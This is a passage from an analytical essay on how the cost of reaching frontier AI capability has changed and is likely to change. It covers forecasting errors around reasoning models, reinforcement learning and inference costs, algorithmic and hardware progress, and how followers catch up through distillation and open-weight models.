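In February 2025, just after GPT-4.5 came out, a forecaster could have used this relation to estimate the cost of GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. With the average k of 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as much compute. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, so GPT-5 would have cost about $11 billion. With the highest and lowest values of k, it would take 16 and 106 times as much compute. But OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later and very likely used less compute than for GPT-4.5. The method had improved, which raised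 b, so the estimate based on k alone was too high by more than a factor of ten.

### How far the forecast overshot

The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, so there are now almost two years of scores to compare with the earlier trend. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

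Suppose that in September 2024 a forecaster had read the price of capability off the slower trend. Training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year and capability 6 points a year, so 6 points seemed to multiply the cost by 3.5. A gain of 14 points would then multiply it by

3.5^(14/6) ≈ 19

If costs kept to their trend, developers gained those 14 points in one year at 3.5 times the starting cost, and the forecast was too high by a factor of more than five.

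This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The cost in question is that of the final training run, and it went on growing 3.5-fold a year.
- An ECI point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.
- Higher spending was what had bought the 6 points a year.

The last assumption is the weakest. Converted to ECI points, Ho and colleagues' average k gives about 9 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute would produce about 6 points a year on its own. The match with the observed gain is probably partly luck, because it leaves no room for a contribution from better methods, and because training compute for most leading models of the time grew much more slowly than for the largest runs.

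The size of the overshoot also depends on when the trend breaks. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to December 2021, put the break in April 2024, before any reasoning model was released. It estimated rates of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. With those rates, the forecaster would have expected costs to multiply by about 10 instead of 19, which is still three times too high.

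Comparing the rates leaves out a one-off jump. In mid-September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts at 137.3, while the line for non-reasoning models is at 132.6, a gap of about nine months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5. If the non-reasoning line continued, it would reach that score in about May 2029. In the almost three years between those dates, the cost of the largest training runs would grow about 40-fold. If those runs cost $1.75 billion in mid-2026, as the cost trend implies, a forecaster using the old line would have expected a model this good to cost about $70 billion.

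Individual models' scores show the change more directly. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 points, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. The reasoning training that DeepSeek added to V3 therefore raised the score by about as much as a year of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive non-reasoning models to train, scored 137.6. That is two points above the trend for non-reasoning models, so spending more on compute still improved performance. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier, had already scored 136.6.

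The acceleration may come partly from the way people measure AI. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It suggests that a shared flaw in measurement might explain why different indices sped up together in 2024. Ho and colleagues have some evidence that their scale tracks something real, because it predicts fairly well how long a task models can complete in METR's tests (R² = 0.85). But this evidence is not fully independent if both measures favour the same kinds of task.

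Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for the break on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, two separate straight lines did best, with a jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep as the first. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply.

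The old forecast was therefore most wrong about skills of that kind. AI research involves a lot of programming, but also deciding which experiments are worth running, which can't be checked automatically. If that judgement is what AI still lacks for a takeoff, the price of a takeoff may have fallen less than the ECI suggests.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

The new gains were cheap partly because, as Amodei pointed out, reinforcement learning was still at the bottom of its curve. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that it added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. A developer could then use ten times as much of it and barely notice the bill. The same tenfold step becomes far more expensive as reinforcement learning grows relative to pretraining:

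| Reinforcement learning before the step, relative to pretraining | Total training compute before and after (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 10% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| Equal | 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 times | 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that each of these steps improves the model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. The first two steps cost so little that a forecaster who had seen only those would badly underestimate the cost of the next two. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggests that the company had reached the third row by July 2025. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that there might be one or two more cheap jumps before the method became too expensive to scale.

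Ord's estimate of the returns comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on a mathematics competition called AIME. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, has a similar slope. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does. In pretraining the model can learn from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may learn only whether a long attempt at a task was right or wrong.

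He then estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take 100 times as much pretraining, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is based on several rough ratios chained together, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### From building a model to running it

Most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from reasoning at greater length, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In Ord's example, the reasoning model produced about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was probably based on. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion a year on answering users' questions, and adding reasoning raises the training bill by $10 million, or 1%. If every answer became 30 times as long, the annual bill for answers would rise to $30 billion, but a forecast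 of training costs would include only the 1% increase.

Few users need long reasoning for every question, so the real increase is smaller. But the full increase matters for anyone who wants a takeoff, since an actor that uses AI systems as researchers would constantly ask them hard questions.

Some of the recent rise in the ECI has also come from using more computing for each answer. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record were "pro" versions, which do this. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro score two and three points higher than their standard versions, equal to about two or three months of progress at the new rate. The training cost of GPT-5.5 is therefore only part of the cost of reaching GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

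Developers can also make the opposite trade by training a smaller model on much more data than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends. This uses more training compute than the model's capability requires, but makes every later answer cheaper. Two models with the same capability can therefore have quite different training costs, depending on how much their developers expect people to use them.

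Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but disputes how long inference costs will remain a burden. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months. Across tasks, the essay estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. An expensive way of reaching a new level can therefore become affordable within a year or two, although the first actor to use it still pays the full price.

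The essay also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read off a small number of points in one company's charts. Better methods can change the slope. In one set of experiments, at a much smaller scale than o1, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it made up such a small part of the cost.

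Progress since then has not slowed in the way Ord's argument might suggest. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose by 12.5 points, slightly faster than 14 points a year. This fits Epoch AI's view that the methods have improved, but it would also fit if developers have started paying the much higher prices in the lower half of the table. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because developers seldom publish how they divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

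### What has to stay constant

Extrapolation has worked best for predicting loss when the method is fixed. Kaplan and colleagues' trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues' prediction held at about 190 times the compute of the runs used to make it. The record for capability is much shorter. The trend for older, non-reasoning models held from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a two-year period in which the estimated cost of a final training run rose about tenfold, from $40 million to $400 million.

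A price read off the existing curve will be right only if several things stay as they were:

- **Method.** A new architecture or a new stage of training can move the curve or change its slope.
- **Data.** The supply of good training data has to grow along with the model.
- **The mix of training.** Tenfold more reinforcement learning can add a tenth to the bill or multiply it by nine.
- **Reasoning per answer.** A model that reasons for longer may reach a higher level at the same training cost.
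- **The tasks.** A trend in mathematics and programming may not carry over to research judgement.
- **Prices.** A change in the price of compute moves the whole curve.

This result only partly supports the premise that capability rises predictably with spending. More compute has reliably produced better models, so an actor with a larger budget can expect some improvement. But the forecaster of 2024 could not have known how much the next level would cost, and the error was about 40-fold in under two years. An estimate that the takeoff threshold lies at $70 billion is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that only a few actors could pay for it.

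The next estimate might instead be too low. The next 14 points could cost more than the last 14 did unless developers make reinforcement learning much more efficient or find another method that is cheap at first. Finding such a method is expensive, because it requires the kind of experiments that already use most of a developer's research computing.

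## How the cost of a fixed level of capability falls

The forecaster of 2024 erred by estimating the cost of a level of capability that nobody had reached. Once a developer has reached a level, the cost of reaching it again is easier to track and falls quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. In these examples, both from Pilz and colleagues, costs fell roughly 3.8-fold and 3.2-fold a year, respectively.

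### One improvement, two effects

Pilz and colleagues write the two conversions from dollars to performance as functions. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and those operations produce a performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, and both improve over time.

A simple version of the model gives numbers. Suppose a dollar buys h operations, and better methods make each operation worth a times what it was worth at some reference date. A developer's effective compute is then a × h × i, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a certain level of performance takes E units of effective compute, its price is

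i = E ÷ (a × h)

When a × h quadruples, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls to a quarter (the access effect). A developer that keeps spending the same amount gets four times the effective compute (the performance effect).

Take the three invented developers from earlier, on a scale where ten times the effective compute adds 10 points. Four times as much adds 6 points:

| Budget | Capability before | Capability after |
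|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 40 | 46 |
| $1 billion | 50 | 56 |
| $10 billion | 60 | 66 |

A model that scores 55 points used to cost $3.2 billion, which only the richest developer could afford. It now costs $0.8 billion, so the second developer can build one too. The improvement that lowered the cost has also let the richest developer reach 66 points for the first time, which no other developer can match. The gap between the two developers is still 10 points, although 10 points may be worth more or less than before.

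### Cheaper chips

Hardware is the easier of the two factors to measure. Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Between 2006 and 2021 it doubled about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues, so the pace has changed little.

The pace is uneven over shorter periods. Price performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to make up most new spending. A developer that delayed a training run in early 2023 to wait for cheaper chips would have gained almost nothing for more than a year.

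### Better methods

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers usually include better training data. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. In that period, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a fall of 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) recounts a similar estimate of about 3-fold a year, based on the prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper chips.

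Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, now thinks the true rate is higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that it is about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Among other things, he doubts his study's assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

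The data are also thin, because developers seldom publish their training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that methods improve 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, a year. Less extreme comparisons give more believable estimates. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies that methods improve 2- to 5-fold a year.

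The rate that matters for the number of actors at a given level of capability is how fast the compute needed for that level falls after someone first reaches it. Scher (2025) calls this catch-up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the level is attainable and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that reached it. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold.

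The individual scores gave rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also thought that later models were better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models had moved part of the cost from training to use. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a wide 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Despite these objections, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for the level DeepSeek had just reached, and Scher agreed that this was quite likely.

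Experiments with small models give much lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the newest recipe and data together reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data alone reduced it 12-fold and better recipes alone 3.7-fold. Patel and Han expect these figures to understate progress at the frontier, because many recipe changes kept very large runs from breaking down, a problem their small runs didn't have. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a rate of 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, based partly on their own experiments.

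| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | none |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining, to 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
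| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall guess | Catch-up, all training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. The low estimates leave out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and anything a follower learns from a stronger model. A developer catching up today can use all three, so 2.8-fold is probably too slow for that developer. The highest estimates are probably too fast, because they partly measure skill at benchmarks.

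### Gains that appear only at large scale

How much compute a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run. By the 2024 estimate, methods had become 22,000 times as efficient since 2012, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for very little of this gain in their own experiments. When they changed one component of a small transformer at a time, most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they hadn't tested, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain.

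Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain exists only in larger runs. Extrapolating the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model of 2023, gives a saving of about 350-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size and data gives a further 3.7-fold saving. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, of which transformers and the balancing rule account for 88% on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues allow for chips. The large figures are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

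An invented method shows what this does to developers of different sizes. Suppose that it cuts the cost of a $10 million model 4-fold, and that the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in the original cost:

| Cost with the old method | Saving | Cost with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4-fold | $2.5 million |
| $100 million | 8-fold | $12.5 million |
| $1 billion | 16-fold | $62.5 million |

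A developer with $2.5 million can now build what used to cost $10 million, and one with $62.5 million can build what used to cost $1 billion. Their budgets differ 25-fold, but building the same models with the old method would take budgets that differ 100-fold. On the scale used above, the gap between them has grown from 14 points to 20, although neither has changed its spending and both use the same method.

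Small developers are also less likely to discover such a method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, reviewed past advances and found that the largest took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small developer would have to wait for a large one to publish the method or let it leak.

Some evidence points the other way. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models most, because they have little room for anything useless. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also found an 8,000-fold fall at modest levels of capability, far more than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can account for. Better data and learning from stronger models, which those experiments didn't test, could explain part of the difference.

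Scale also affects how far anyone can project the old rate. The saving from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew for years because developers kept training larger models. But the cost of a capability level first reached with a transformer already reflects that saving, so only further improvements can lower it. Gundlach and colleagues give an example with mixture-of-experts models, a kind of transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Successively larger models of this kind seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2-fold.

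If this were the full explanation, the cost of matching a capability level first reached today would fall much more slowly than 2.8-fold a year. Scher's results are evidence against that, because almost all the models in that comparison were already transformers. Anson Ho similarly notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

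### The price of using a model

Of the well-documented costs, the price users pay has fallen fastest. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured for Epoch AI the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

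How fast the cost falls depends on the subject and on how recently someone first reached the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that costs fall 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors arrive.

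These figures all give the price of running an already trained model. A developer can lower that price without making the model cheaper to build, by accepting a smaller profit or by using investors' money to cover a loss. It can also find ways to answer questions with less memory or computing, but Patel and Han point out that this does not reduce training compute.

Developers sometimes lower the price of use by spending more on training. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model a quarter of the most efficient size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 12 times as much data. Training then takes about three times the compute, but each token of an answer takes only a quarter as much. The price of use would fall fourfold while the cost of building the model tripled. Patel and Han estimate that frontier developers train on up to 100 times as much data as is most efficient under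 the formula, partly because reinforcement learning also requires the model to produce so many answers.

The first reasoning models had the opposite effect, adding far more to the cost of each answer than to the cost of training.

The 13-fold figure is far from settled, even as a measure of the price of use. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or only about 2-fold. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

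The two studies probably differ so much because Roodman followed the cheapest model that could reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including buyers' more expensive choices. The cheapest option is the better guide to what a careful buyer could pay. But Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions showed signs of having got into training data moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, while hardly changing the ranking of the models. The same problem could affect a rate based on only five benchmarks.

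### From $1 billion to $10 million

For the cost of training, the chip and algorithm rates can be multiplied. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the cost of a fixed level falls

2.8 × 1.49 ≈ 4.2-fold a year

A model that costs $1 billion today would cost $240 million in a year, $57 million in two years and $14 million in three. The time it takes to reach $10 million, a hundredth of the original price, is

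log(100) ÷ log(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years

Methods contribute about 70% of this fall on a logarithmic scale, so the answer is most sensitive to the number that researchers know least well:

| Case | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 1.57-fold a year | 2.3-fold | 5.4 |
| Methods improve 2.8-fold a year | 4.2-fold | 3.2 |
| Methods improve 10-fold a year | 15-fold | 1.7 |
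| Methods improve 20-fold a year | 30-fold | 1.4 |
| Methods improve 2.8-fold a year, but chips don't improve | 2.8-fold | 4.5 |
| Chips improve, but methods don't | 1.49-fold | 11.5 |

Using Roodman's 13-fold rate by mistake would give 1.8 years, which happens to be close to the result for Anson Ho's guess but is the answer to a different question.

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of a given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. That is about 4-fold a year, which gives 3.3 years, nearly the same result as the example. This is weak confirmation, because the projection used much the same trends in chips and methods.

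The example assumes that the rate stays constant. If training costs behave like the price of use, they will fall fastest at first, and a developer that can afford $100 million will reach the capability sooner than a constant rate implies. The $1 billion also covers only the final training run. Salaries and failed experiments don't become 4.2 times cheaper every year, although a follower may be able to avoid many of those experiments.

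### When methods or chips are withheld

The assumption that everyone shares every improvement has become less realistic as developers have grown more secretive. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Large companies such as Google also design their own chips, which they can probably use earlier and more cheaply than their customers can.

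Suppose the leader in the example keeps every new method secret and nobody else finds any. After 3.2 years, the leader can rebuild its $1 billion model for $10 million. Everyone else has gained only from cheaper chips and would need about $280 million to do the same. A rival with the same budget would have 1/28 of the leader's effective compute, which puts it 14 points behind on the scale above. The leader still gets the full performance effect, but the access effect for everyone else almost stops.

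Secrecy this complete is unlikely to last for years. Methods spread when employees change companies, when information leaks and when other researchers have the same idea. It may be more accurate to treat secrecy as a delay. If outsiders get each method a year after the leader, the $1 billion model costs them $2.8 billion at the start, and its cost falls to $10 million after 3.9 years instead of 3.2. A year of secrecy would therefore delay them by a little under nine months, because chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

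Withholding chips has a smaller effect than permanently withholding methods, as the table shows. CNAS expected that by 2027 developers restricted to older chips would pay roughly ten times as much for the same training. It still thought they could match frontier models two to three years after the leaders built them, as long as improvements in methods remained widely available. For a developer cut off from both newer chips and other developers' methods, the price would fall only through methods it discovered itself, and the large experiments needed to discover the best ones would cost it more than they cost the leader.

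## How followers catch up for less

Few developers work in that much isolation. A follower can usually read what others publish, hire people who have worked for the leader, train on a leading model's answers or download a model that someone else paid to build. The argument for few actors assumes that none of these shortcuts gets a poorer developer past the takeoff threshold in time. Each shortcut removes some of the cost and leaves the rest:

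| Route | What the follower avoids paying for | What it still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Much of the search for ideas that work | Data, the whole training run and experiments to make the ideas work |
| Staff who change employer | Some of the leader's dead ends | Salaries, data and the whole training run |
| Distillation | Much of the work of producing good training data | A base model, reinforcement learning and access to the stronger model |
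| Open-weight models | Pretraining | Post-training and the chips to run the model |
| Stolen weights | All the training behind the stolen model | The chips to run it and any further training |

### Methods and the people who know them

Followers can sometimes catch up knowing only that something can be done and roughly how. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's debut. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and probably took about half the training compute. Anson Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and also describes how quickly developers copied OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Several had their own reasoning models within months, and Ho has heard that Anthropic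 needed only about two weeks. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while a very rough estimate for o1 is ten times that.

A follower that uses a known method must still pay for a training run. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a technique from DeepSeek that saves computing on long texts by processing only the most relevant parts, but Z.ai still pretrained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. If GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, as its successor GLM-5.2 does, pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $15 million at the middle of Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices.

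Developers also choose what to publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's parameters but not its training data or the methods specific to it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Someone who has worked on a model knows unpublished details like these, including which experiments failed, and can take that knowledge to a new employer.

But the leaders can outbid almost anyone for such people. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI estimates that the gap is about twofold even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Some people leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but others leave poorer employers, especially universities, for richer ones.

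### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distil a model, a follower sends it many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes little data. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's larger models cost about $25–30 per million output tokens in May 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000–120,000.

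DeepSeek's smaller models were versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their scores show how much of R1's ability survived:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mostly easier problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
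| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, it kept very little.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a different student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as teachers. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the teachers' reasoning. On MATH, the same change raised the score only from 11% to 12–16%, far below what a Qwen model half its size had scored. Qwen had probably learned much more mathematics before distillation began, although differences in the amount of data could also matter. A follower with a weak base model may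 therefore gain little from a strong teacher.

Anson Ho thinks distillation could let a follower develop a broad set of abilities with several times less compute. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini scores 4.4 points lower on the ECI, which is about four months of progress at the frontier.

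Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning entirely, because a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

### Starting from someone else's weights

A developer that starts from an open-weight model avoids pretraining. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and use it commercially, so another developer could have started from the same base, though it would have needed post-training as good as Z.ai's to match GLM-5.3.

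Followers can take this route only while someone keeps publishing good models. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta, once the main champion of open release, has wavered. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A thief could copy the parameters of even the leader's unreleased models, which nobody can download or distil. But the parameters don't include the data, code and experience that produced them, so the thief might be able to run the leader's current model without being able to build the next one.

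Running a model is far cheaper than training it. A copy of a model like GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, or roughly ten H100 chips, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, renting them costs $130,000–260,000 a year, which a university department or a criminal gang could afford. Once the model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

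An organisation that only runs a downloaded model does not count as an actor here. It could become an actor by using the model to help train a better one, but then the number of chips it has would matter again. A thousand sets of ten H100s would cost $130–260 million a year and could run a large artificial workforce, since each set can work on many requests at once. But an actor with a hundred times as many chips could run a workforce a hundred times larger.

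### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing followers with leaders, because the best open models now come mainly from Chinese companies with much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic.

From January to May 2026, open models were on average four months behind the best models on the ECI, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day of that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which it would have matched the best model of any kind. An open model counted as a match if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. Requiring its actual score to be higher would lengthen the lag to six months.

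The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6 points, more than the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but less than Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress. I therefore think six months summarizes this evidence better than four.

In October 2025 Epoch AI had found that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. In mid-2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini. Because the method changed slightly and the estimates are imprecise, the increase from three months to four is not good evidence that followers are falling further behind.

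Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, and it had grown since R1's release in January 2025. Developers of open models may be training for the public tests more than their rivals do. Some of the difference could also come from the outside companies that host open models for private testing, since a poor set-up can lower a model's score.

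Hacking ability has had the closest scrutiny, because an open model that is good at it can't be recalled. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without help. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier on the short tasks, and matched one released almost seven months earlier on the networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Open models from January to September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the lag in general performance at four to eight months, based on outside data.

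DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed a larger difference between short and long tasks. It matched a five-month-old Claude model on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network, where an attack takes 32 steps, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. But if followers generally do worse on long tasks, scores on short tasks will make them look closer to automating AI research than they are.

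By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, with a score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The gap can look very different on a single benchmark. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

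### Models nobody outside has tested

All these lags start from the day a leading developer released its model. If the developer had the model for some time before that, the true lag is longer:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

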